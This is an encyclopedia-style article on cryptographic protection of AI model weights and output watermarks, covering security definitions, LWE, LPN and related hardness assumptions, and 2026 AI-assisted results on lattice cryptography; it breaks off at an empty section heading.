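# Cryptographic protection of AI model weights, fingerprints and watermarks

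## What is protected, from whom, and what a security proof promises

Cryptographic protection of AI models is a branch of applied cryptography that aims to keep a trained model secret, let its owner recognise copies, and mark its output so that the holder of a key can tell where the output came from. The field borrows its standard of evidence from encryption. A scheme counts as secure when somebody has proved that breaking it would mean solving a mathematical problem for which nobody knows a fast method.

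Training a neural network produces its weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large language model) that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with the weight file can run the model without the developer's involvement and retrain it to behave differently. The research organisation RAND calls the weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work because they result from the developer's spending on data, algorithms and computing power.

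Besides the secrecy of that file, one may want to protect the identity of the model and the origin of its outputs. A developer who suspects that a rival's product is a copy needs a fingerprint, a property of the model that survives copying and that the developer can demonstrate. A school or a social network may want to know whether a particular model wrote an essay or drew a picture, which requires the output itself to carry a watermark. A developer who chooses to publish the weights has given up secrecy but may still care about identity and origin.

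### Four attacks

The simplest attack is to copy the file containing the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, the security company Irregular's summary of a report it wrote with RAND, lists 38 distinct routes to the weights and describes possible attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations.

An attacker can also rebuild the model from its answers without touching the file, which researchers call model extraction. Distillation, a looser version, means training one's own model on another model's outputs. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that in July 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, called this "stealing" when discussing the Chinese model Kimi K3. Encrypting the file does not prevent extraction or distillation, because both use only the answers that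 the developer sells.

In the remaining attacks, an attacker erases a mark to pass off a machine's text as human or a stolen model as original, or forges one to blame a model for harmful content it never produced. In *SoK*, a survey of watermarking, Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024) add that the attacker must keep the content useful, because anyone can remove a mark by ruining the text. They also note that a stolen key usually makes both attacks easy, though neither requires one.

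A claim that a watermark is secure means little until we know what the attacker has access to. It matters whether they can request more outputs marked under the same key, whether they hold the weights or a second model that can paraphrase, and whether they can submit texts to the detector. If they can query the detector, it also matters whether it returns only yes or no, or a score they can lower little by little.

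### Where a mark can hide

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-4's vocabulary has 100,277 of them. The model uses the prompt and the tokens written so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again, until it draws a special token that ends the answer.

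The program uses a random number to draw each token. Suppose only "yes" and "no" are possible, and "yes" has probability 0.7. The program picks a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and writes "yes" if u is at most 0.7. In *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) compute u from a secret key instead. A reader still sees "yes" seven times in ten, but the key holder can recompute every u and find that the text matches those numbers far more closely than chance would explain. If "yes" had probability 1, u would make no difference and the token could not carry a mark. Guarantees for text therefore apply only to answers with enough entropy. The entropy of a given answer is −log₂ of its probability, which is roughly the number of random bits used to generate it.

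Diffusion image generators get their randomness at the start, when the program fills a block with Gaussian noise (numbers drawn from a bell curve). The model then removes the noise step by step, guided by a numerical encoding of the prompt, until a picture remains. In *CLUE-MARK* (Shehata, Kolluri and Saxena, 2024), the block holds 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers, and 50 steps turn it into a picture of 512 by 512 pixels. The owner can plant a keyed pattern in the starting noise. Because the process can be approximately reversed, a detector can estimate that noise from the finished picture without knowing the prompt.

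### Keys, adversaries and advantage

A key is a secret string that the owner draws at random. The security parameter, written λ, sets its length. A larger λ gives a longer key, which should make attacks harder. An adversary is any algorithm that tries to break the scheme, and it is efficient if its running time stays below some polynomial in λ, such as λ³. A probability is negligible if, as λ grows, it eventually falls below 1/λ^c for every constant c. For example, 2^−λ is negligible, but 1/λ¹⁰ is not.

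A distinguisher D is an adversary that interacts with one of two black boxes and then outputs 0 or 1. Its advantage measures how much its verdict depends on which box it had:

advantage = | Pr[D outputs 1 with box A] − Pr[D outputs 1 with box B] |

A distinguisher that ignores the box has advantage 0, and one that is always right has advantage 1. Definitions in this style tend to give the attacker a lot of power. In the guessing game of *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025), for example, the adversary chooses the language model, so security cannot depend on a favorable choice of model.

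### What a mark can promise

**Undetectability** requires that D have only a negligible advantage in telling whether a box contains the unmarked model or the marked version. D may send any prompts to the box and to a separate copy of the unmarked model, choosing each prompt based on earlier answers. The mark therefore cannot lower quality in any way an efficient test could measure, because such a test would be a distinguisher. The definition must be limited to efficient adversaries, because an attacker with unlimited time could run the detector under every possible key and see whether one flags suspiciously many answers.

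Distortion-freeness is a weaker guarantee that covers only a single answer. An owner can achieve it by reusing one secret list of random numbers for every answer, but the model then gives the same reply whenever someone repeats a prompt.

**Soundness** means a low false-positive rate. For any text fixed in advance, the detector has only a negligible chance of flagging it under a randomly drawn key. This probability depends on the random choice of key, so the guarantee makes no assumption about how people write. In contrast, detectors that rely on style have led to false accusations against students, and they wrongly flag non-native writers of English more often.

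**Robustness** means that the detector still finds the mark after a stated kind and amount of change. No scheme can guarantee this for every change, because someone could replace the whole answer with a page from a Dickens novel, which a sound detector must not flag as marked.

**Unremovability** limits how much quality an adversary may sacrifice to remove a mark, rather than how much they may change the marked object. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) defines it by a game. A challenger marks an object, such as a model's weights, and gives it to an adversary, who returns an altered version. The adversary wins if the detector does not find the mark and the loss of quality is below a set limit. An adversary who could train an equally good model alone would win by returning that model instead. The definition is therefore achievable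 only against adversaries who do not fully know the unmarked object.

A text watermark cannot be both undetectable and unremovable if the service lets users fix the opening words of an answer. An attacker can request one token, add it to the opening, and repeat this until the answer is complete. Undetectability guarantees that each of these tokens has practically the same distribution as in the unmarked model, so the assembled answer carries no mark. Christ and colleagues proved in a 2023 paper that this attack works against every undetectable scheme.

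**Unforgeability** covers attackers whom soundness leaves out. Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026) observe in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* that soundness protects only against text written without any knowledge of the key, and that even one marked answer reveals something about the key. Their forger collects marked answers and may query the detector, or even hold the detection key if it is public. The forger wins by producing a flagged text that is far from every answer received. A robust detector cannot satisfy a stricter rule that counts any flagged text as a forgery unless it is an exact copy of a real answer, because an attacker could change a few words of a real answer to make it offensive and the detector would still flag it. Zhao and colleagues prefer to keep the strict rule and run two tests on the same mark, a tolerant one for detection and an exact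 one for assigning blame.

Some deliberately crude marks show how easily these properties come apart.

| Mark | Undetectable | Sound | Survives a few changed words | Unforgeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Append the same secret 128-bit string to every answer | No | Yes | Only if the changes miss the string | No |
| Favour words from a secret half of the vocabulary, and count the distinct ones | No | Yes, for long texts | Yes | No |
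| Append a digital signature, which only the key holder can compute but anyone can check | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Redraw the whole answer until a keyed function of it gives b zeros | Yes, for varied answers | Up to an error rate of 2^−b | No | No |

### A reduction, step by step

The redrawing mark is a warm-up example from *Undetectable Watermarks* with a short proof. It uses a pseudorandom function F, which takes a key and a text and returns b bits. The owner redraws an answer until F returns b zeros for it, and the detector checks for those zeros. Problem X is to distinguish F, under an unknown key, from a truly random function R only by submitting texts and looking at the results. R assigns b fresh coin flips to every new text. Assume that b is at most λ and that no single answer has probability above 2^−5λ.

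Now suppose that somebody has a distinguisher D that spots the mark with advantage ε. It becomes a solver for problem X as follows.

1. The solver receives a sealed box that contains either F or R, and starts D.
2. When D sends a prompt to the possibly marked model, the solver draws a draft from the ordinary model and submits it to the box. It repeats this until the box returns b zeros, then gives that draft to D.
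3. When D wants an answer from the unmarked model, the solver simply runs the model.
4. If D's verdict is "marked", the solver answers "F"; otherwise it answers "R".

With F in the box, D interacts with exactly the marked model. With R in the box, coin flips independent of the content decide which draft is used, so D receives what the unmarked model would have written, unless a draft repeats and R returns the same bits as before. Even if D sends 2^λ prompts, the solver needs only about 2^2λ drafts, which form fewer than 2^4λ pairs. Each pair coincides with probability at most 2^−5λ, so the probability of a repeat is at most about 2^−λ. The solver's advantage is therefore at least roughly ε − 2^−λ. If problem X is hard, that advantage is negligible, and so is ε.

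This argument is a reduction, which means it turns any efficient attack on the scheme into an efficient solution of the problem. The toy scheme is limited because the solver needs about 2^b drafts per prompt and contradicts the hardness of X only if it is efficient, so b can grow no faster than log λ. At b = 10, the owner generates about 1,024 drafts for each answer, and the detector still flags one unmarked text in 1,024. Serious schemes avoid this trade-off by marking token by token. Many of them also replace X with a problem about noisy equations, such as learning with errors (LWE), its continuous version (CLWE) or learning parity with noise (LPN), but the argument has the same structure.

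### Three gaps in any such proof

A reduction is a conditional statement, and its condition may be false. Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, based one of their proofs partly on the hardness of the planted XOR problem, which is to detect a sparse hidden relation among random n-bit strings. Their first version assumed that the problem stays hard when the number of strings grows in proportion to n. An anonymous reviewer for CRYPTO 2024 pointed them to a theorem that disproves this. They reduced the number of strings to a smaller power of n, which avoids the attack and preserves all their results. A separate proof based only on learning parity with noise (LPN) was unaffected. The original reduction was valid, so checking it more carefully would not have revealed the false assumption.

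"Negligible" describes what happens as λ grows, but a working system has one fixed λ. Reductions can also weaken the guarantee: in the planted XOR proof, a distinguisher with advantage ε yields a solver with advantage of only ε/r, where r is the number of hidden relations. Engineers therefore quote bits of security, where k bits means that the best known attack takes about 2^k operations, and they often choose parameter values that no theorem covers. Shehata and colleagues do so openly. The original hardness theorem for CLWE requires γ, which sets how finely the hidden pattern repeats, to be at least 2√n, or about 11.3 for their blocks of n = 32 numbers. They use γ = 2 because a coarser pattern is easier to recover from a picture. They support this choice with a failed attack of their own, and recommend it only against attackers with at most 1,000 samples, of which one picture supplies 512.

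Finally, an attacker may do something the definition does not cover. The first version of Christ and Gunn's paper also claimed robustness for long texts, using a definition in which edits could not depend on the key. But a long answer contains several codewords made with the same key, so an edit to a later passage could depend on an earlier one, and therefore on the key, and the claim did not follow. They fixed this by masking each codeword with random bits. Lin and colleagues note that most earlier pseudorandom codes have the same restriction, so their guarantees do not cover an attacker who has already seen marked text. A later construction, the "ideal" pseudorandom code, removes the restriction.

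Other attackers need no mathematics. In the "emoji attack", a user asks the model to put an emoji between every two words, then deletes the emojis. This destroys any watermark that depends on unbroken runs of tokens, including the one from the main scheme in *Undetectable Watermarks*, though that paper's proof of undetectability is still correct.

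## The hard problems behind the schemes

For most of the schemes that protect weights or mark outputs, the security proof assumes that it is hard to solve linear equations whose right-hand sides are slightly wrong. The equations may be over whole numbers, real numbers, bits or polynomials. A theorem ties the difficulty of some versions to an old problem in geometry, but the evidence for others is little more than a record of failed attacks. In 2026, AI systems found new attacks on several related problems, so it matters which version a scheme uses.

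### Why a random key needs average-case hardness

An owner chooses a key at random, so an attacker faces a random instance of the underlying problem. If most instances are easy, a few hard ones do not protect the owner.

NP-hardness is the best-known sign that a problem is difficult, but it concerns only the worst instances. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for all its instances would also give a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. One example is deciding whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match. If the network has 1,000 points and a coin flip decides each possible link, it almost certainly contains four points that all link to each other and therefore need four colours. For such networks, a program that always answers "impossible" is right nearly every time, even though the problem is NP-hard.

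In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published an encryption scheme based on subset sum, the NP-hard problem of choosing numbers from a list so that they add up to a given target. Adi Shamir broke it in 1982. The lists used as keys had a hidden regularity that made them much easier to solve than the hardest lists.

A worst-case to average-case reduction converts every instance of some problem Y into random instances of a problem X, so anyone who can solve X for random keys can solve every instance of Y. To trust that random keys are secure, the model's owner then only has to assume that some instances of Y are hard.

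### Lattices and short vectors

For the best-supported schemes, Y is a question about lattices. A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of n independent vectors, which form its basis:

L = { z₁b₁ + … + zₙbₙ : z₁, …, zₙ are integers }

A lattice has many bases, and its short vectors are much easier to find from some than from others. For example, the vectors (8, 33) and (3, 14) generate a lattice in the plane, but they don't make it obvious that its shortest nonzero vector is 3·(8, 33) − 7·(3, 14) = (3, 1), of length about 3.2. A method that goes back to Lagrange and Gauss finds this vector immediately in two dimensions, but nobody knows a fast method for several hundred dimensions.

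The approximate shortest vector problem with factor f is to find a nonzero lattice vector at most f times as long as the shortest one. Its yes-or-no version, GapSVP, is to decide whether the shortest vector has length at most 1 or more than f. The related problem SIVP is to find n independent lattice vectors that are all short.

The difficulty of the problem depends on the approximation factor f. Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász published the LLL algorithm in 1982. It runs in polynomial time but guarantees only a factor that grows like 2^(n/2). The standard algorithms need time exponential in n to guarantee a factor that is a fixed power of n. Sieving, which finds the shortest vector itself, takes about 2^(0.292n) steps.

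Cryptography needs approximation factors of about n or more, and for those GapSVP is almost certainly not NP-hard. Dorit Aharonov and Oded Regev showed in 2005 that once the factor reaches roughly √n, both "yes" and "no" answers have short, checkable proofs. If such a problem were NP-hard, every problem in NP would have short proofs for its "no" answers, which few theorists believe. Confidence that lattice problems are hard therefore rests on decades of failed attempts to solve them efficiently.

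### Learning with errors

Regev introduced learning with errors (LWE) in 2005. The secret s is a list of n numbers modulo q. Each sample consists of a uniformly random list a, also of n numbers modulo q, and the value

b = ⟨a, s⟩ + e mod q

where ⟨a, s⟩ = a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ and e is a small random error. The usual choice for e is a rounded bell curve of width αq, where α is the error rate. The search version asks for s.

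Here is an instance with n = 2 and q = 17, in which every right-hand side is off by at most 1:

- 3s₁ + 8s₂ ≈ 10
- 14s₁ + 6s₂ ≈ 5
- 6s₁ + 10s₂ ≈ 14
- s₁ + 3s₂ ≈ 8

Solving the first two equations exactly, as if they had no errors, gives s = (11, 12), which misses the third equation by 2 and the fourth by 5. The secret is (5, 12), with errors of +1, −1, 0 and +1, and a search through all 289 candidates shows that no other fits. Each further unknown multiplies the number of candidates by q. Elimination makes the problem harder, because scaling and adding equations enlarges the errors until they hide the information about the secret.

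Undetectability requires the decision version of LWE to be hard, meaning that an attacker can't tell samples (a, b) from uniformly random pairs. For a prime q of polynomial size, Regev showed that this is no easier than finding s. Someone with a distinguisher can test the guess s₁ = g by adding a random number r to the first entry of each a and r·g to the corresponding b. The results are still LWE samples if the guess is right and uniformly random if it is wrong, so the distinguisher shows which is the case. Each coordinate takes at most q guesses.

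A similar trick shows that no particular secret is safer than a random one. Adding ⟨a, t⟩ to every b, for a uniformly random t, gives samples for the secret s + t, which is also uniformly random. With t = (1, 1), the right-hand side of the first equation above becomes 10 + 11 = 21, or 4 modulo 17, and the new secret is (6, 13). Anyone who finds s + t can subtract t to recover s.

That handles the secret. Regev's main theorem does much more, because it starts from an arbitrary lattice, with no randomness. The reduction works roughly as follows.

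1. Draw lattice points at random with bell-curve weights of a very large width r. This is easy when r is large enough.
2. Write each point in terms of the basis and reduce its coordinates modulo q. Because the bell curve is so wide, the result is almost uniformly random whichever lattice one started from. These coordinates serve as the lists a.
3. Take a target close to a point of the dual lattice (the vectors whose inner product with every lattice vector is a whole number). Its inner products with the sampled points supply the noisy values b, so an LWE solver can find the nearest dual point.
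4. Use that ability in a quantum computation that produces lattice points from a narrower bell curve, of width r√n/(αq). Return to step 2 with these points.

The errors must satisfy the condition that αq is at least 2√n so that each round at least halves the width. After enough rounds, the sampled points are short vectors, which solves the lattice problem within a factor of about n/α.

Step 4 makes the reduction quantum. Even an LWE attack that runs on a classical computer would yield only a quantum algorithm for lattice problems, so the theorem supports the hardness of LWE only if lattice problems are hard for quantum computers. Chris Peikert removed the quantum step in 2009, and Zvika Brakerski, Adeline Langlois and colleagues improved the result in 2013, though both classical proofs have drawbacks.

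| Reduction to LWE in dimension n | Type | Modulus q | Lattice problem that backs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regev (2005) | Quantum | Polynomial in n | GapSVP and SIVP in dimension n |
| Peikert (2009) | Classical | Exponential in n | GapSVP in dimension n |
| Brakerski and colleagues (2013) | Classical | Polynomial in n | GapSVP in dimension about √n |

Peikert's proof takes a random lattice point, shifts it slightly and uses the LWE solver to undo the shift. If the lattice has no short vectors, the solver succeeds. If it has one, two lattice points could equally well have produced the shifted point, and the solver must sometimes return the wrong one. Without the quantum step that narrows the bell curve, Peikert had to start with the width that classical algorithms can produce, which requires a q of about 2^(n/2). Brakerski and colleagues brought q back down by increasing the LWE dimension.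 For n = 1,024, their theorem relies on the hardness of problems on lattices of dimension about 32, where an ordinary computer easily finds the shortest vector.

None of these theorems determines how secure a deployed system is. ML-KEM, a US encryption standard from the same family, draws its errors from between −3 and 3, well below the width that Regev's proof requires. Errors this small are safe only if attackers get few samples, because Sanjeev Arora and Rong Ge showed in 2011 that with enough samples, very small errors allow an algebraic attack that takes less than exponential time. Engineers treat the reduction as evidence that the design has no structural flaw, and choose the parameters by bits of security.

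### The continuous version

Continuous learning with errors (CLWE) replaces whole numbers modulo q with real vectors. Joan Bruna, Oded Regev, Min Jae Song and Yi Tang defined it in 2021. The secret is a random direction w, a vector of length 1 in n dimensions. A sample consists of a Gaussian vector y and the number

z = γ⟨w, y⟩ + e mod 1

with a Gaussian error e of width β. The attacker must tell such pairs from pairs in which z is uniformly random.

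The homogeneous form drops z and keeps only vectors y for which z would be close to 0. Its density is proportional to

exp(−π‖y‖²) · Σₖ exp(−π(k − γ⟨w, y⟩)²/β²)

where k runs over all integers. The first factor is an ordinary Gaussian cloud. The second is large only where γ⟨w, y⟩ is close to a whole number, so it cuts the cloud into thin parallel layers about 1/γ apart, which researchers call Gaussian pancakes. For n = 100 and γ = 20 the layers are 0.05 apart, while the cloud has a standard deviation of 0.4 in every direction. Anyone who knows w can project the points onto it and see the layers. Projected onto almost any other direction, the points follow an ordinary bell curve. This is why the problem suits a watermark in Gaussian noise.

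Bruna and colleagues gave a quantum reduction from worst-case GapSVP and SIVP to CLWE and its homogeneous form. It requires γ ≥ 2√n and a ratio γ/β that is at most polynomial in n. The bound on γ has the same origin as Regev's bound on αq. It is also close to the smallest γ that rules out a known subexponential attack. The cloud's variance along w differs from its variance in other directions, and this difference shrinks exponentially in γ² as the layers get closer together. An attacker can measure the difference with about exp(γ²) samples, up to a constant in the exponent. For γ well below √n, as in the image scheme of Shehata and colleagues, the attack therefore takes less than exponential time in n.

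The problem's hardness also depends on the error. Song, Ilias Zadik and Bruna showed in 2021 that if β is exponentially small, the LLL algorithm recovers w in polynomial time from slightly more than n samples.

In 2022 Aparna Gupte, Neekon Vafa and Vinod Vaikuntanathan found a direct, classical reduction from LWE to CLWE. An efficient attack on CLWE would therefore give an efficient attack on LWE, without relying on a quantum reduction. They also showed that γ can be below √n if w has few nonzero coordinates. A γ of roughly √ℓ is then enough, up to logarithmic factors, where ℓ is the smaller dimension of the LWE problem that the hardness now comes from. A designer can thus use coarser layers, but security then rests on an easier problem.

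### Noisy equations over bits

Learning parity with noise (LPN) looks like LWE with q = 2. The secret is a string of n bits. Each sample gives a random string a and the parity of the secret bits at the positions where a is 1, flipped with probability p. Errors in bits can be rare but not small, so LPN lacks the geometry on which the lattice reductions depend.

In the simplest attack, the attacker picks n samples, assumes that all of them are correct and solves them by elimination. Each attempt succeeds with probability about (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 500 and p = 1/8, the attack takes about 2^96 attempts. If p falls to 1/√500, or about 4.5%, it takes only about 2^33. Designers who want a low error rate therefore need much longer secrets.

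For a constant error rate, Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman found a faster method. They sort the samples by the first block of bits in a and add pairs that agree on this block, which cancels it. After several rounds, only one unknown bit is left. But each addition combines the errors of two samples. If parities are wrong 10% of the time, the sums after five rounds are right only about 50.04% of the time, and the attacker needs millions of them to distinguish this from chance. With the best block size, the running time is 2^O(n/log n), slightly below exponential.

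No theorem based the hardness of LPN on a worst-case problem until 2019, when Brakerski, Vadim Lyubashevsky, Vaikuntanathan and Daniel Wichs proved a limited one. Their worst-case problem is to find the nearest codeword of an error-correcting code when the given word is wrong in only a fraction of about (log n)²/n of its positions. This problem is only mildly hard, because a quasi-polynomial algorithm solves it in time of about n raised to a power of log n. The theorem also covers only LPN with an error rate of 1/2 − 1/poly(n), where the samples carry almost no information. Applications typically use much lower error rates, for which no such theorem is known.

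Planted XOR, the other assumption in Christ and Gunn's codes, has even weaker support. An attacker receives m strings of n bits and must tell whether they are all uniformly random or whether there is a secret set of t positions in which every string has an even number of ones. For n = 1,024 and t = 4 there are about 46 billion possible sets, but the attacker doesn't have to try them all. If the strings are written side by side as columns, the secret set corresponds to four rows that add up to zero, so the attacker can list the sums of all 524,000 pairs of rows and look for two equal sums.

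In general this shortcut takes about n^(t/2) steps, so t has to grow with n for the scheme to be secure. But in a code t cannot grow much faster than log n, because each bit that an editor changes can flip the parity, and the owner's test weakens exponentially as t grows. With t around log n, the attack takes quasi-polynomial time. No known worst-case problem reduces to planted XOR, and researchers trust it because attacks on it and similar problems have failed. The bits of security that remain at the lengths of real texts have to be calculated separately for each code.

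### Rings and modules

Plain LWE is slow and bulky. Hiding 768 secret numbers with a square system of equations takes a table of 768 × 768 = 589,824 random coefficients. Ring-LWE shrinks the table by making each row determine the next. The secret, the coefficients and the errors all become polynomials with n coefficients modulo q, and xⁿ counts as −1. In nearly all applications n is a power of two, and the resulting system of polynomials is called a power-of-two cyclotomic ring. For n = 2,

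(a₀ + a₁x)(s₀ + s₁x) = (a₀s₀ − a₁s₁) + (a₀s₁ + a₁s₀)x

so two random numbers yield two equations, where plain LWE would use four. At n = 256, 256 numbers do the work of 65,536.

Module-LWE lies between plain LWE and Ring-LWE. Its secret is a list of k such polynomials, where k is the rank. Rank 1 gives Ring-LWE, and polynomials of degree zero give plain LWE. ML-KEM-768 uses n = 256 and k = 3, so nine polynomials, or 2,304 numbers, replace the table of 589,824. Even so, *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025) puts the traffic for one key exchange at 2,272 bytes, compared with 64 for a modern elliptic-curve exchange.

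The structured problems also have worst-case reductions. As *Beyond LWE* (2026) recounts, the original theorem for Ring-LWE is a quantum reduction from the approximate shortest vector problem on ideal lattices, which have the same symmetry as the ring. Langlois and Damien Stehlé proved the counterpart for Module-LWE and module lattices. Martin Albrecht and Amit Deo showed that anyone who can solve Ring-LWE with larger errors and the much larger modulus q^k can also solve rank-k Module-LWE modulo q. In power-of-two rings, the two problems are therefore equivalent up to polynomial factors.

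Daniel J. Bernstein has long objected to calling this strong evidence. On the cr.yp.to blog (2026), he argues that attacks have weakened ideal-lattice problems so much that no expert would now choose them as a foundation, yet the Ring-LWE theorem assumes they are hard. *Beyond LWE* argues that the quantum algorithms for ideal lattices weaken the foundations without changing concrete security, because they achieve only subexponential approximation factors, which are far too coarse to break a real scheme. Both points can be true because the reduction runs in one direction only. If ideal-lattice problems were completely broken, the theorem would no longer support Ring-LWE's hardness, but Ring-LWE might still be hard.

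Until late 2026, the practical argument for using structured lattices was that attackers gained nothing from the structure. According to Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, the most practical attacks essentially ignore the structure and treat the lattice as generic. In August, *A Hybrid Post-Quantum Encryption Architecture with Self-Hosted Key Management* (2026) still called the absence of any quantum algorithm that meaningfully beats classical lattice methods "the strongest statement the field knows how to make".

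### Attacks from July to November 2026

The first break that year was in HAWK, a scheme outside the LWE family and a candidate for a US digital signature standard. Its security rested on the difficulty of recognising when two structured lattices are rotated copies of each other. In July, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), researchers using the model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that significantly weakens it. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attack reduced the work needed to recover a key from 2^64 to 2^38 for HAWK-256, the smallest version, and the estimated number of logic gates from 2^150 to 2^108 for HAWK-512 and from 2^288 to 2^182 for HAWK-1024.

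The two larger versions therefore remained impractical to break, and the attack still takes exponential time. But a signature scheme that loses 42 bits during a competition is unlikely to win, and *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026) reports that the design team withdrew HAWK. Anthropic said that the method does not extend to the other signature candidates or to lattice cryptography in general.

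Quantum algorithms for a related problem have also raised doubts about the security of plain LWE. A quantum computer can convert LWE samples into quantum states that each combine a random point with copies of it shifted by multiples of a secret. Recovering the secret from such states is the extrapolated dihedral coset problem. *A quasi-polynomial time quantum algorithm for the extrapolated dihedral coset problem* (Bai, Jangir and colleagues, 2025) solves it in quasi-polynomial time for moduli that are powers of two. *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) does the same for smooth moduli, which have only small prime factors. Its author found the main result in conversation with ChatGPT-5.6 Sol.

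Neither algorithm breaks LWE with standard parameters, because both use a quasi-polynomial number of states and the known conversion from LWE produces only a polynomial number. An attacker would need an algorithm that uses fewer states or a conversion that produces more. In August 2026 Daniel Simon, a pioneer of quantum algorithms, posted a draft that claimed to solve the original dihedral coset problem in polynomial time, which would have threatened LWE directly. Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry responded with a theorem against the approach. They said they knew of no way around it but did not claim that none exists. Their theorem still stood after Simon posted a revised draft in October.

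A third line of attack needs no quantum computer. In the autumn, as The News' *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions* reports, models from OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that certain logic puzzles with n variables take time exponential in n. Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, used ChatGPT to work out what follows for Ring-LWE with binary secrets. The derived running time is

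2^O(N/√log N), with N = mnr

where m is the number of samples and r the number of bits kept of each coefficient. The square root of a logarithm grows extremely slowly. Using base-2 logarithms, the exponent shrinks by a factor of only 10 when N reaches 2^100. Smart's document describes the sizes at which the method would start to pay as astronomical and does not present it as a practical attack.

### The results of 30 November 2026

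On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, reporting results that an internal Claude model found. The most prominent paper gives a quasi-polynomial quantum algorithm for cases including module lattices of small rank over power-of-two cyclotomic rings. Hours earlier, when only that paper's title was public, Aaronson (2026) had concluded in *Now It Can Be Told* that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE "can no longer be considered quantumly hard".

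The details narrow that verdict. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time. CIRG, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, is a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, several of whom had received the results two weeks earlier. For module lattices of rank k over rings of degree n, and leaving out polynomial factors, the algorithm takes

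n^(poly(k) · log n)

quantum steps. For a fixed rank this is n^O(log n). Suppose for a moment that the constants and the rank cost nothing, so that the time is 2^((log₂ n)²). At a degree of about a million the exponent is 400, whereas an attack that costs 2^(0.292n) has an exponent above 300,000. Asymptotically, the structure is a serious weakness.

At real sizes, the neglected terms dominate. With n = 256, the same formula gives 2^64, but a factor of 16 in the exponent would raise this to 2^1024. CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against ML-KEM-512 or ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of the matching signature standard. (Some copies of the news stories lose the superscript and print "21000", and NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) applies the number to qubits rather than operations.) Older attacks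 on ML-KEM-512 need much less computation than the new one but are still far from practical.

Rank also matters for how the standards can be changed in response. ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach higher security levels by raising the rank k and leaving n at 256, while the speedup applies as n grows. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an update in which Aaronson accordingly wrote that the effect on encryption may depend strongly on whether the algorithm's dependence on rank can be improved. CIRG expects improvements in the near future but leaves open whether they will make any practical system easier to break.

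Encryption that allows computing on hidden data is more exposed in principle, because its efficient schemes keep the rank at 1 and use degrees in the thousands. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers* reports that Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, thinks the result affects two of these schemes, BFV and CKKS. GSW, a much slower scheme, uses plain LWE and is unaffected. The signature standard FN-DSA depends on another structured problem, NTRU, and Ryan includes it among the schemes whose strength cryptographers should reassess.

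Plain LWE has no ring structure for the algorithm to exploit. Anthropic found no better quantum attack on mainstream unstructured lattice systems, and no better classical attack on mainstream lattice systems, structured or unstructured. The other three papers are more reassuring than the first. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* says that, among other things, the set shows how a solution to one lattice problem helps to solve another and refines estimates of how well existing techniques work. CIRG judges that these findings strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices and are meaningful evidence in favour of the systems built on them. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic's long-term confidence fell for structured lattices and rose for unstructured ones.

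CLWE benefits from this too, since its hardness comes from LWE and general lattices. LPN and planted XOR are unaffected because they are not lattice problems and their standard forms have no polynomial ring to attack.

Institutions mostly told users to continue as planned. CIRG recommended continuing the move to the new standards, choosing the highest security level an application can support, and combining schemes with different mathematical foundations. It reasoned that delay would leave people with older systems that a much smaller quantum computer could break. The US standards agency NIST said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

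### Undisclosed weaknesses in algorithms now in use

A separate set of discoveries caused more official alarm, though much less is known about them. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thezvi links these findings, not the lattice papers, to the warnings US agencies had issued on 2 December. The next day Google and Mozilla announced they would move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve.

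Since ML-KEM and ML-DSA rest on Module-LWE, the statement gives no reason to doubt LWE or CLWE. It does not mention LPN or planted XOR. Watermarks that carry a digital signature are more exposed, because anyone who can break the signature scheme can forge the mark, even if the rest of the construction is sound. An owner who signs with an older scheme cannot tell whether it is one of the algorithms in question until the two companies name them.

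## Encrypting weights in storage and during computation

A stored file of weights is usually encrypted with AES, a US standard from 2001 that scrambles data in 128-bit blocks under a secret key. No proof shows that breaking AES would require solving a known hard mathematical problem, and trust in it comes from 25 years of failed attacks. With a 256-bit key, even a quantum computer would need about 2^128 steps to search all keys. The hard part is protecting the key, because the weights must be decrypted before ordinary hardware can run the model.

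### Encrypted weight files

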